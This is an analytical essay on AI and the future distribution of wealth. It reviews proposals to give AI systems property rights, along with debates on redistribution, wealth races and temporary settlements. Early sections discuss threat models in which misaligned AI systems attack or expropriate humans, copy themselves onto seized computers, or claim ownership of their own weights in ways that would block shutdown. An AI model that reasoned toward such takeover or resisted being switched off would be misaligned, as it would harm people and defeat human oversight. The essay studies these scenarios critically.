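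Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the property and contract rights that companies have. They use a simple game to show why even misaligned systems might then keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein start from a conflict in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to delete AI systems would not reliably solve this, because humans would have to give something up to keep it and the AI systems would expect them to break it.

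In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each party, and they can keep trading for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. But with a discount factor d for each exchange, all future trade is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. Frequent trade makes this condition easier to meet. At a thousand exchanges a year, it would be enough to value next year's gains at 55% of this year's.

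Mutual attack also remains stable in the final version of the game, because a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, as with the owners' payments to the public. Contract rights make peace possible, but each side still has to expect the other to keep it.

The larger difficulty is that humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will provide it. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, and was short of chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. If it was short of energy instead, it would do the maintenance itself, because people use energy too. It would then have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein also mention trading resources, but this would stop once the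 AI systems had bought what they wanted. In a footnote, they suggest that people could prolong the peace with a system that would destroy valuable resources after a takeover. This is a switch-off device on a much larger scale, with the same dangers. The argument is therefore weakest when human labour has no value, which is the case that matters most here.

### Property as protection for the obsolete

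Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property would have a reason to leave humans alone, even if they did not want human labour and humans lived entirely on their investments. He compares this to the position of Alaskans. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of all their rights and divide about $1 trillion of property. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because doing so would make everyone else wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921, when industrial output fell by about 80%, though a civil war was under way at the same time.

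In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objects that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing, including humans, without alarming any AI that still worked. Assadi replies that each generation of AI would expect to become obsolete, so a rule that the useless lose everything would eventually threaten all of them. This is a good answer as long as AI keeps improving. It fails for an AI that expects to remain the most capable, although Assadi thinks even that AI might leave humans' property alone, for fear that weaker ones would stop working for it.

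Filan also points out that AI systems would gain more from theft than human conquerors do, because an AI could run copies of itself on stolen computers. Americans who seized Alaska could not use the land to copy themselves. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so a threatened group could leave nothing worth stealing. Filan expects valuable computers to become better protected, and both accept that the question is open.

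Assadi's argument holds only if many AI systems of different abilities join the human economy gradually. He puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in AI software at only 5–10%. His counterexample is Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century killed or removed the native population and took all the land. The two societies had met suddenly, shared no legal system, and had no authorities who could negotiate with each other. Lermen expects something similar from a group of AI systems, which might agree to respect one another's property but leave humans out of the agreement, much as humans ignore the boundaries dogs mark on trees.

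Letting AI systems own property could also conflict with human control over them. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give them inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the compute they need to exist. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, report that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others, oppose AI rights because such rights might stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would still allow a reversible shutdown that saved the system's state, much as it allows quarantine or detention before a trial. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Companies don't raise this problem because governments can already dissolve them.

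The public tax base would shrink unless AI systems paid tax too. If AI systems owned half of all capital and were exempt, a 30% tax on capital income would raise 15% of that income instead of 30%. Companies would also have less reason to build AI systems that could keep their wages. Assadi suggests that developers could keep a stake in each system's earnings, or train systems to hand over their wages by choice. Filan replies that anyone who could train an AI to do that could probably train it to leave humans alone, and would hardly need the property rights. Assadi answers that later generations of AI may drift away from the values of the first.

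A reader of *ai rights for human safety*, an online post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. They could, without stealing. If they began with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 18% a year while human wealth grew by 10%, they would own half after about 65 years. By then human wealth would have grown about 500-fold, so people could be extremely rich and still depend on the AI systems continuing to think theft was a bad idea.

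## Whether fair sharing has to be designed in advance

Most of these safeguards would be easier to set up now, while people can still strike, vote and sue. This is one reason many writers think fair sharing won't come about by default and needs deliberate work before the transition. Their position depends on three claims: the default would be unfair, an unfair division would be hard to undo, and people already know enough to design something better. If people could easily correct a bad division later, there would be no hurry, and if nobody can yet design a better one, early work might only make a mistake permanent.

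Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "default". If it means leaving today's laws unchanged, income would become far more unequal than in any country on record, and hardly anyone defends that. But laws change, and the more serious opponents of designing fair sharing in advance expect voters, legislators and markets to keep responding to events, as they have before.

### The forecast Marx got wrong

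In *Liberalism Forever*, a paper from August 2026, Goldstein and Salib make the fullest case for relying on existing institutions. They define liberalism as market economies with democratic governments that correct market failures. They think this system, with adaptations, is the best way to run even the far future.

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real pressures in early industry, such as falling wages and accumulating capital, and predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. But wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. Nobody could have foreseen the details. They write that it was inconceivable that someone who would have mined coal in the nineteenth century might work as an ultrasound technician in the twentieth.

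The comparison is weaker than it looks because labour kept its value throughout. Full automation would end governments' need for workers and soldiers, as well as the upward pressure on wages that Trammell and Patel describe.

Goldstein and Salib argue that labour need not become worthless even if AI did everything better, because companies would still hire people as long as AI had more valuable things to do. Suppose checking a delivery takes an AI one minute and a person one hour. If a minute of AI time earns $100 elsewhere, a company would pay a person up to $100 for that hour. If computers became so plentiful that the minute earned one cent, the company would pay at most one cent. High wages are therefore possible, but they would depend on a shortage of computers that AI companies are trying to end.

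### Whether trade spreads wealth

Goldstein and Salib also argue that whoever first seizes a resource will not necessarily keep the benefits. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and an owner who holds out for a higher price gives others a reason to invent a substitute. They therefore prefer clear, medium-sized private holdings in space to common ownership or equal division, even if the holdings go to whoever gets there first.

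However, trade moves assets without making the seller poorer. Suppose someone has claimed 1,000 asteroids that are worth $1 million each to her and $3 million each to a mining company. If she sells them for $2 million each, they go to a company that can use them better, and her fortune doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion. Standard Oil lost its dominance partly because the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, but the breakup made Rockefeller richer because his shares in the successor companies rose in value.

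Trade can also be slow to correct a poor initial division. In the early nineteenth century, Georgia gave almost three quarters of its land to white settlers in eight lotteries. Surveyors divided each area into equal plots, but plot sizes differed between areas. Winners could sell at once. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, found that the original plot size predicted average farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect disappeared only after 150 years. In 1880, badly sized farms still lowered land values by about 20%.

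These results concern farm size, not wealth. But merging two neighbouring farms is an easier correction than spreading a fortune among people who have nothing to offer in exchange. Later sales between settlers also returned nothing to the Creeks and Cherokee, whom the authorities had driven off the land.

*Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, by the economist Cory Smith, compares neighbouring land where a checkerboard formula had produced different patterns of ownership almost at random. Land where ownership was once concentrated is now worth 4.5% less and has 23% less fixed capital, such as buildings. These effects are 23–64% as large as they were historically, so about 150 years of trade have removed only part of the damage. Land that went to homesteaders is still more productive, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Economist Finds Land Policy Stretching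 Back to the American Frontier*.

AI might speed this up by making bargaining very easy. Goldstein and Salib expect that badly allocated resources would then change hands quickly, but they acknowledge that the main remaining question would be who starts with what. Until now, people who started with nothing could sell their work. If nobody needs that work, most of the correction for unequal starting positions has to come from politics.

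### Whether voters would insist on a share

Goldstein and Salib expect politics to provide fair sharing. According to Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a summary of an interview with them, they regard inequality as a comparatively boring problem with a known solution, taxes and transfers. They argue that voters do not want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, the people demanding redistribution would no longer be a small disadvantaged group.

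They also adopt Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that extending the vote makes a promise to share believable. Since that argument depends on elites fearing revolution, they suggest that new technology could put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed. But a commenter on their essay pointed out that engineered viruses mostly endanger people, and would be less of a threat to a state that ran largely on machines. The state might also want to reduce the danger posed by a population that could make such viruses. The commenter is probably right that the ability to destroy things is a poor foundation for democracy.

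A better argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains what rulers do by how many supporters they need. A ruler with $100 billion to spend who depends on 100 generals can give them $1 billion each, which is enough to buy their loyalty. An elected leader with the same budget and 80 million voters could give each voter only $1,250, and so may win more support by spending the money on hospitals and research that everyone can use. By the same logic, if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax or expropriate it and lose little by doing so.

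This would work even if nobody's labour were valuable, as long as the losers of elections obeyed the results. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might not need human supporters.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. A government that owns its oil can ignore its citizens, but one that taxes privately owned AI depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. This dependence protects the public only if ownership is already widespread. They expect redistribution to spread ownership, which is a reason to start redistributing early.

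Democracies have also reversed course on redistribution. The top rate of American income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988 and is now 37%. In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society*, one host takes Piketty to see the recent rise in inequality as a blip in a long movement towards equality, while the other takes him to see it as a dangerous reversal. On either reading, elections give people repeated chances to choose redistribution but don't guarantee any particular amount.

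They might also be too slow. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing the best policy. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold during a four-year presidential term.

### Other ways the unequal forecast could fail

In an earlier essay, Scott Alexander listed eight reasons why the wealth ranking might not freeze at the singularity. One is that well-aligned superintelligences might level out human differences on their own initiative, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. Alexander is not optimistic about this, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to follow their own moral judgement, and both companies and governments would rather have systems that obey them. Telling AIs to do so might also be unwise, since nobody can be sure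 how well aligned they are.

Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. Voters who accept large fortunes as necessary for growth might feel differently about immortal plutocrats who don't work. If taxes limited the growth of their fortunes to 12% a year while the economy grew by 15%, the plutocrats' share of wealth would halve about every 26 years.

In another of his scenarios, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 while investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. A billionaire would by then have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much. A person whose payments began a year later would have about a thousandth of the saver's wealth, so in an economy like this the starting date could matter more than the size of the payment.

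In most of his remaining scenarios, inequality matters less. Rich and poor might live on different planets and never meet, or move into virtual worlds where everyone can have whatever they like. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* urges well-off people in Silicon Valley to make art, give to a cause or discover something instead of trying to escape a future underclass.

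Abundance is a good argument for a modest settlement, because if relative shares really stop mattering, the settlement only has to guarantee everyone enough. Someone still has to provide that guarantee, because a person without income or property would be poor however rich everyone else was.

### Why delay could make sharing harder

Moving 30% of all capital to the public takes the same share from its owners in 2030 as in 2050, so arithmetic alone is no reason to hurry. Those who want to act early argue that by 2050 the owners will be less willing to agree, or harder to compel.

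Agreement on sharing is easiest while nobody knows who will win. A company, for example, has far less to lose by signing a windfall clause while the windfall is still remote. Workers also have bargaining power now that they may later lose.

*In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Guthmann, 2026) takes this reasoning furthest. Guthmann proposes that just before artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, the state take all long-term control of capital from private owners, then hand it to an ASI whose constitution requires it to give everyone good and roughly equal lives. Guthmann accepts that socialism is less productive, but thinks even 1% of capitalism's efficiency would be plenty by then. The paper argues that redistribution should come before ASI because it seems "improbable to instantiate after ASI".

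A commenter replied that this sounds more like enlightened despotism under a ruler nobody can challenge. Guthmann concedes that the plan is half-baked. It also has a timing problem. A factory that costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year would recover only $60 million if its owner expected to lose it in three years, so nobody would build it. If the state announced the date, investment would dry up while the economy still depended on it. If it kept the date secret, voters couldn't debate the plan. Another commenter suggested keeping capitalism and making everyone a capitalist, which would let people keep investing.

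Trammell and Patel doubt that later redistribution would be harder in every respect. As long as democracy lasts, governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

But capital could leave a high-tax country faster when returns are higher. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If she reinvests all her earnings in the other country, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but after about two years at 20%. The country that attracted the most capital might then outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could threaten anyone who tried to punish it for its low taxes. On this argument, countries should agree on taxes before growth speeds up.

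There might also be little time for reform once the transition begins. In a comment on *On owning galaxies*, Alexander compares changing the economic order at that point to starting a communist revolution mid-transition. Another commenter objects that new elites often overthrow old ones when technology changes. Either way, people who own nothing would have little control over the outcome.

Some early steps would take little effort. Alexander suggests that the government ask AI companies whether their systems should obey the company or the government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House might be enough to change the answer now, but the consequences could be enormous. The risk is that a future autocrat would inherit the same obedient systems.

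### The rush to own something first

Expecting a freeze can change behaviour long before one happens. "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," a young man in the AI start-up scene told a San Francisco news site, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes people who first mention the "permanent underclass" as a joke but are working harder than ever to stay out of it. Introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Qureshi reports her finding that some people who build advanced AI are partly trying to secure their own future. These are anecdotes from one unusual place, but they concern the people who decide how carefully AI is built.

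The advice implied by Trammell and Patel's model would make this worse. Under the model, anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future should accumulate capital early, invest in private AI companies and take large risks. Most who do this will go bust, but they have no other way to catch up with the rich. They would also have a reason to oppose any safety rule that delayed their profits.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a race of this kind. When transformative AI arrives in the model, it takes over all labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

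share = k<sup>λ</sup> / (sum of k<sup>λ</sup> over all households)

Here k is a household's wealth and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same. The table's second column applies the formula to two households, one with three times the other's wealth. The interest rates come from Maresca's simulations, which use two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive.

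| λ | Richer household's share of AI labour | One-year interest rate, later arrival | One-year interest rate, earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 99% | 10.9% | 18.5% |

Interest rates rise because owning capital also brings a share of the AI labour, and anyone who lends money instead of buying capital wants compensation for giving up that share. All households in the simulations start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so they all consume less without any of them getting a larger share than the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

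Maresca admits that the predicted saving rates, which start at around 80% of output, are extreme. Real people differ in wealth, and most don't expect transformative AI soon. The most useful result, in the first row, is that if people believed everyone would get an equal share of the AI labour, the race would disappear at once, years before anyone received anything. A vague promise wouldn't achieve this, because people would still save in case the government broke it.

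A drawback of equal shares is that households in the simulations save less because they expect to be richer later. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital.

### A full settlement, a minimum or waiting

A full settlement would fix everyone's share of income, capital and space before the transition. A minimum would secure a small but growing share now and leave the rest to be decided later. Waiting would leave everything to future governments. The table shows the main loss from each option, depending on whether and when full automation arrives.

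| Strategy | Within a few years | After several decades | Automation stays partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full settlement now | Hasty drafting, with errors that may become permanent | Decades of lower investment under outdated rules | Heavy taxes on an economy that still needs people to work and save |
| Minimum now, revision later | The minimum may be all that people ever get | Later governments may repeal it or let it shrink | Little, if payments grow only with automation |
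| Waiting | The owners of the machines may decide alone | The likely winners become known and refuse to share | Little, apart from help for displaced workers |

People writing a full settlement are likely to make mistakes because they have never seen the economy it is for. For example, if a constitution fixed Sam Altman's proposed 2.5% tax on company value, nobody could easily raise the rate when faster growth made it too low.

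Goldstein and Salib also warn against bold designs in general. Suppose a small, well-meaning group seized power to build an ideal society and had a 20% chance of achieving 50% of the best possible value. On average it would achieve 10%, far less than ordinary liberal institutions that reliably achieved 45%. These numbers are invented, and the argument applies more to a coup than to a law that a parliament passes in the usual way.

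Some longtermists would instead postpone permanent decisions until humanity has reflected for a long time. Goldstein and Salib object that at 3% growth an economy becomes roughly 360 times as large in 200 years, so a long pause would require governments to hold back even ordinary growth. A shorter delay is easier to imagine. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would leave ten more years to draft and correct rules.

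Forethought favours explicitly temporary commitments. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations on permanent agreements started in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Other countries joined partly because the American-led terms weren't final.

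Nineteen years could be far too long in a fast transition, since an economy that doubled every year would grow about 524,000-fold in that time. Forethought suggests that laws could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. Rules could also take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

A tax could work the same way. Suppose the tax rate on capital income rose by 0.6 percentage points for every point that income other than employee pay rose above half of total income. At the American share for late 2026, which was 50.4%, the rate would be about 0.24%. It would reach 15% if that share rose to three quarters, and 30% if employee pay disappeared. Rising house rents could also push up the rate, so the measure would need to exclude them.

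The economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a similar combination, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors. If AI only moved people between jobs, workers would receive longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages. A small tax on the digital sector would also fund a "Digital Dividend" that could grow if AI replaced more workers.

The weakness of any temporary rule is that the winners might have the most power when it comes up for renewal, so what happens if nobody agrees is crucial. If payments stopped on the expiry date, owners could end them by refusing to negotiate. Owners who wanted a change would have to offer something if payments instead continued at the last agreed rate until both sides accepted a new one. Intelsat's interim agreements similarly continued until the permanent ones took effect.

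On balance, a minimum of this kind seems best, because it loses little if automation is slow or partial and secures something if it is fast. Since it might never be revised, it would have to start large enough to live on or grow automatically until it was.

Goldstein and Salib are closer to this position than their title suggests. They say they are not arguing for complacency and that institutions may need radical updates. Their main example is voting. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters and buy elections. They suggest capping AIs' combined share of the vote or limiting how fast they can reproduce, and think many such rules would have to go into constitutions. Those rules would have to be in force before AI voters outnumbered everyone else, so even a plan that left all redistribution to future elections would need some design in advance.
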